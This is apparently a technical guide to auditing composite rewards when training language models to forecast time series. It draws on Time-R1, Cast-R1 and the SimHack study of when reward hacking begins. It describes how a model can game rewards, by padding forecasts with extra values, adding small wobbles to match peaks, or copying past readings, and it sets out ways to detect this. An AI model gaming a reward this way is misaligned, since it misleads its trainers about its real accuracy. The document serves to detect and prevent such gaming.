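*Too many values.* The completeness factor stays at 1 for an overlong answer, and the formula assumes that the program has already aligned the forecast with the true series. To test how the program handles extra values, the developer can add 24 wildly wrong ones after a good 24-hour forecast, then move them to the front. If the program keeps whichever stretch fits best, a model could write several forecasts and get credit for the most accurate one. An answer with two different values for the same hour tests for the same weakness.

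Wind power can stay at zero through a calm day, which gives the true series a standard deviation of zero. The normalisation in Cast-R1's reward divides by that standard deviation. The developer should check that the rule for such a day, or for a series with no peaks, doesn't give every forecast a bonus regardless of its accuracy.

For event forecasts, the developer can take the starting model's probabilities on a few hundred resolved questions and move each one ten percentage points towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. If the total reward rises while the Brier score gets worse, some other term rewards exaggeration. The developer can also score an answer of 50% to every question and, where the model names its own answer, "Unknown" with zero confidence.

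### What to record during training

Hand-made forecasts test only the loopholes that the developer has thought of. The model may find others during training, and the total reward won't reveal them because it goes up when the model games it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, therefore recommends saving every answer in full, with its component scores and flags for particular behaviors. The developer can also use the saved answers to investigate a new suspicion without repeating the run.

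Suppose two runs start from the honest attempt above and both raise the average reward from 0.86 to 0.96. In the first, the normalised error falls from 0.5 to 0.23 and the model still matches half the peaks. In the second, the error stays at 0.5, but the model matches all the peaks by adding small wobbles to its forecast. The two reward curves look the same, but plotting each component separately shows the difference.

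The plot should also include a measure that the reward leaves out. For forecasts of numerical series, this could be the error in the day's maximum value, or the forecast's error relative to the error from repeating the previous day's values. The measure should use series that the model doesn't train on.

One outside measure may not be enough. On wind power, Cast-R1 had the lowest mean squared error (MSE) of the 16 systems that Tao and colleagues compared, but only the third-lowest mean absolute error. MSE gives more weight to large misses, so the two measures can rank models differently even without any reward hacking.

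At regular intervals, the developer should plot:

- each component's mean, and its spread within groups
- each component's correlation with the advantage
- at least one forecast measure that is not in the reward
- simple counts, such as values per forecast, peaks per forecast and missing tags

The table lists patterns that call for a closer look.

| Pattern | Possible cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
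| Total reward rises, outside measure stays level or gets worse | A component is easy to game | Read the answers with the highest rewards |
| Peak score rises along with the number of forecast peaks, error unchanged | Small waves or jitter | Rescore with a minimum height |
| Forecasts vary much less than the true series | Flat lines | Compare with a flat-line baseline |
| Forecasts closely match the past readings | Copying | Test on weeks when the pattern changed |
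| A component has no spread and a high mean | The model has learned it | Check what now drives the updates |
| A component has no spread and a low mean | No answer satisfies it | Give partial credit or fine-tune first |
| Accuracy has a negative correlation with the advantage | Other components outweigh it | Change the weights |
| Probabilities gather near 0 and 100% | Division by the group's standard deviation | Use reward minus mean |

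A correlation from one group of eight has a standard error of almost 0.4 when the true correlation is near zero. Averaging over 100 groups reduces the error to about 0.04, which is small enough to distinguish a component with some influence from one with none.

Developers often also track KL divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, notes that KL divergence combines all the changes into one number, whatever their direction. A model that learns the daily cycle and one that learns to draw tiny waves could therefore have the same KL divergence. According to the survey, measuring length or formatting is useful against known faults, but dealing with faults one at a time can't work in the long run.

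It also describes Evaluator Stress Tests, which make controlled changes to a model's outputs during training. A forecasting version could add random noise of a hundredth of a degree to each forecast and score it again. The error would hardly change, so a clear rise in reward would point to a loophole, even if the model hasn't started using it.

A developer who finds a fault can search saved versions of the model to learn when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an AI agent that was given this task. In the three cases where it succeeded, the agent first looked broadly across training, then found two versions between which the behavior changed, and narrowed the gap. In a fourth case it compared only the first and last versions, which can show that hacking exists but not when it began. Most of the shortcuts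 in the successful cases left visible traces, such as repeated words or templates. Small waves in a forecast are similarly visible, but a slow drift towards overcautious forecasts may be harder to date.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict, before a training run, when hacking would start. They defined the start as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. They studied coding, where a program can label each answer fairly reliably, and did not test forecasting.

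Their data come from 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, with models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. An answer earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed either the full tests or a weaker check. In one setting, the weaker check was a test function that the model could write itself. In the other, it was a few examples printed in the question, so the model could pass by writing code that returned their answers.

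SimHack tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each programming problem, without simulating the language model itself. It estimates from a few real runs how these probabilities change after each update, including how a rewarded hack on one problem makes hacks on others more likely. It can then simulate a run with different settings many times and give a range of times when hacking might begin.

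Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the onset of hacking in eight training setups for the larger one. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate based on five real runs of each setup. The predicted ranking of the setups had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ranking, compared with 0.67 for the ranking from the five real runs. Both methods had zero error on one setup, probably because hacking didn't take over within the time allowed. Without that setup, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

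How often a model hacked the reward before training didn't determine when hacking set in during training. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark, and repeated runs with the same settings reached it at different times. Seeing no hacks in the first hundred steps, or in one pilot run, is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Sampling more answers per problem could make hacking start earlier, presumably because a rare hack is more likely to appear and be rewarded. Hacking also started earlier when the easiest problems came first than it did with many other orderings. Deng and colleagues suggest that this ordering concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct answers are left to compete with the hacks. They used SimHack to pick four orderings from a hand-designed set. In real runs, these delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on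 average compared with four standard orderings.

Both findings could matter for forecasting, though nobody has tested them there. Time-R1 draws 48 answers to each prompt, and Cast-R1 trains on simple series before complex ones. A forecast is harder to label than code because it can combine a real trend with a fake wave. A developer would first have to define a hack, for example as a forecast with more than twice as many peaks as the true series.

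### The ablations of Time-R1 and Cast-R1

After training, the usual way to judge a component is to train again without it, which is called an ablation. Luo and colleagues did this for Time-R1. The table shows test MSE on three datasets, with the ablations ordered by their effect on ETTh1, a dataset of hourly oil temperatures.

| Removed from Time-R1 | ETTh1 | ETTm2 | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.88 | 5.67 | 1,354 |
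| Completeness | 5.88 | 6.32 | 1,359 |
| Seasonal part | 6.01 | 6.02 | 1,463 |
| Trend | 7.48 | 6.69 | 1,767 |
| Peaks and troughs | 7.86 | 8.59 | 2,316 |
| Overall error | 10.09 | 9.74 | 2,749 |
| All reinforcement learning | 13.22 | 12.59 | 3,424 |

Luo and colleagues trained the model only on ETTh1, so the other two columns measure how well it transfers to unfamiliar data.

The overall error term matters most on every dataset. Without it, reinforcement learning still achieved 43% of its full improvement on ETTh1, reducing the MSE from 13.22 to 10.09. The trend and seasonal terms probably explain much of this, since together they measure nearly the same error.

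The paper's text describes overall error and the trend and seasonal terms as the most important, but its table ranks peaks and troughs second on all three datasets. The text may be referring to the combined effect of trend and season, but no row of the table shows the result of removing both.

The row for peaks and troughs needs particular caution because it may contain transcription errors. Of its six figures, three for MSE and three for mean absolute error, five have the same four decimals as another figure in the same column. For example, the MSE on ETTm2 is 8.5940 in this row and 12.5940 without reinforcement learning. On Wind it is 2316.0214 in this row and 2816.0214 for a model trained without dates in the prompt. Separate training runs would almost never produce such matches.

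The printed accuracy formula changed between the 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper, but all the ablation figures stayed the same, so those figures can describe only one of the two rewards.

Cast-R1's ablation removes the trend and seasonal terms together.

| Removed from Cast-R1 | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.06 | 3.47 | 1,332 |
| Completeness | 6.10 | 3.98 | 1,576 |
| Peaks and troughs | 7.85 | 5.98 | 1,745 |
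| Trend and seasonal parts | 8.45 | 6.68 | 1,831 |
| Overall error | 13.44 | 12.73 | 3,147 |

The overall-error term again matters most. When Cast-R1 was trained without it, its forecasts were worse on all three datasets than those of any of the four forecasting models it can call, so it would have done better to copy any one model's forecasts unchanged. On ETTh1, those models had errors between 7.51 and 10.88 on their own. Perhaps the remaining terms rewarded harmful revisions, or training failed to correct a habit the language model already had. The component scores for that run would help to decide between these explanations, but Tao and colleagues don't report them.

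On ETTh1, removing the completeness term raised the MSE by less than 1% but the mean absolute error by 46%, from 1.32 to 1.93. A developer who looked only at MSE would conclude that the term has no effect on this dataset.

In both systems, removing the reward for peaks and troughs raised the MSE. This is surprising, because a bonus for peaks can only move the forecast that earns the most reward away from the one with the lowest expected MSE. Most likely, the bonus helps the model learn faster, for example by moving it away from flat lines, and neither model trained long enough for the conflict between the bonus and the MSE to matter. Tao and colleagues also suggest that the structural terms may give the model an additional training signal. Neither table shows how well the models placed their peaks, which the term was added to improve.

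### The limits of removing one term

An ablation compares a component's chosen weight with a weight of zero. Half or twice the chosen weight might work better than either, so if removing the component raises the error, the developer knows only that some positive weight helped in that setup.

Removing a component also changes the influence of the others. In the earlier example with invented spreads, accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with the advantage. Without the terms for peaks and troughs, accuracy would be the whole reward, so the correlation would be 1. Runs with and without those terms would therefore also differ in how strongly they train for accuracy.

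Removing one component at a time can understate the value of components that overlap. If a reward contained the same accuracy term twice, removing either copy would change little, which could make both look useless. Overlap may partly explain the small effect of Time-R1's seasonal term, since the overall error term also penalises seasonal mistakes. The completeness term could instead look unimportant because earlier fine-tuning had already taught the model to write nearly all the values.

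Results also vary between training runs. The published Time-R1 results are averages over three runs. Tao and colleagues give single figures for Cast-R1 and acknowledge that small differences need estimates of uncertainty. If the MSE typically varies by 5% between runs with the same settings, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 4%. The 34% rise in MSE on ETTh1 when the peaks-and-troughs term is removed would stand out, if the figure is right. The 2.3% rise when the seasonal term is removed would not, and confirming it would take about 38 runs of each kind.

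The true variation could be larger. Luo and colleagues report an MSE of 5.88 for Time-R1 on ETTh1, while Tao and colleagues report 8.99 with the same input length and horizon. Neither paper explains the gap, which is bigger than the effect of removing any Time-R1 component except overall error. The papers also seem to swap the labels of two datasets. PatchTST, a standard model, has errors of 16.39 on ETTm1 and 5.84 on ETTm2 in one paper, and the reverse in the other. The middle columns of the two tables above may therefore refer to the same data.

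### A better experiment

Neither ablation table includes a model trained on overall error alone, so a developer can't tell from them whether the composite reward beats a simple one.

A better design would keep the accuracy term in every run and switch the other three terms (trend and season, peaks and troughs, and completeness) on and off in every combination. That gives eight rewards, including accuracy alone and the full composite. Three runs of each make 24 runs, with each of those three terms on in 12 and off in 12.

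Removing one term at a time would need only four rewards, so the same 24 runs would allow six of each. But each comparison would be between two groups of six runs, and its standard error would be about 40% larger. This design would also miss cases where two terms are useful only together or can replace each other. If 24 full-size runs cost too much, the developer can use a smaller model to narrow down the choices, as long as they confirm the final comparison at full size.

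Once the developer knows which terms help, they can try each at half and twice its weight. One more run could test whether a peak score helps because of the information in it, by replacing the score with a placebo calculated from the peaks of a different series. The placebo should have a similar spread but no connection to the right answer. If it lowers the error as much as the real score does, the benefit doesn't come from learning where the peaks are.

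The developer should choose the measures before seeing any results. For an operator watching oil temperatures, these might be the MSE, the timing and height of each day's peak, and the share of forecasts with all 96 values. Incomplete forecasts should count as failures, because leaving them out would favour a model that stops early on hard days. The developer should also set aside a stretch of later data and use it only after picking the reward, the weights and the stopping point.

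A person still has to do some of the checking. The developer can usefully show a reviewer the forecasts on which the reward and the outside measures disagree most, mixed with ordinary ones and plotted without their scores. If the reviewer keeps picking out the same odd shape among the highly rewarded forecasts, the developer can add forecasts with that shape to the bad ones used to test the next reward.
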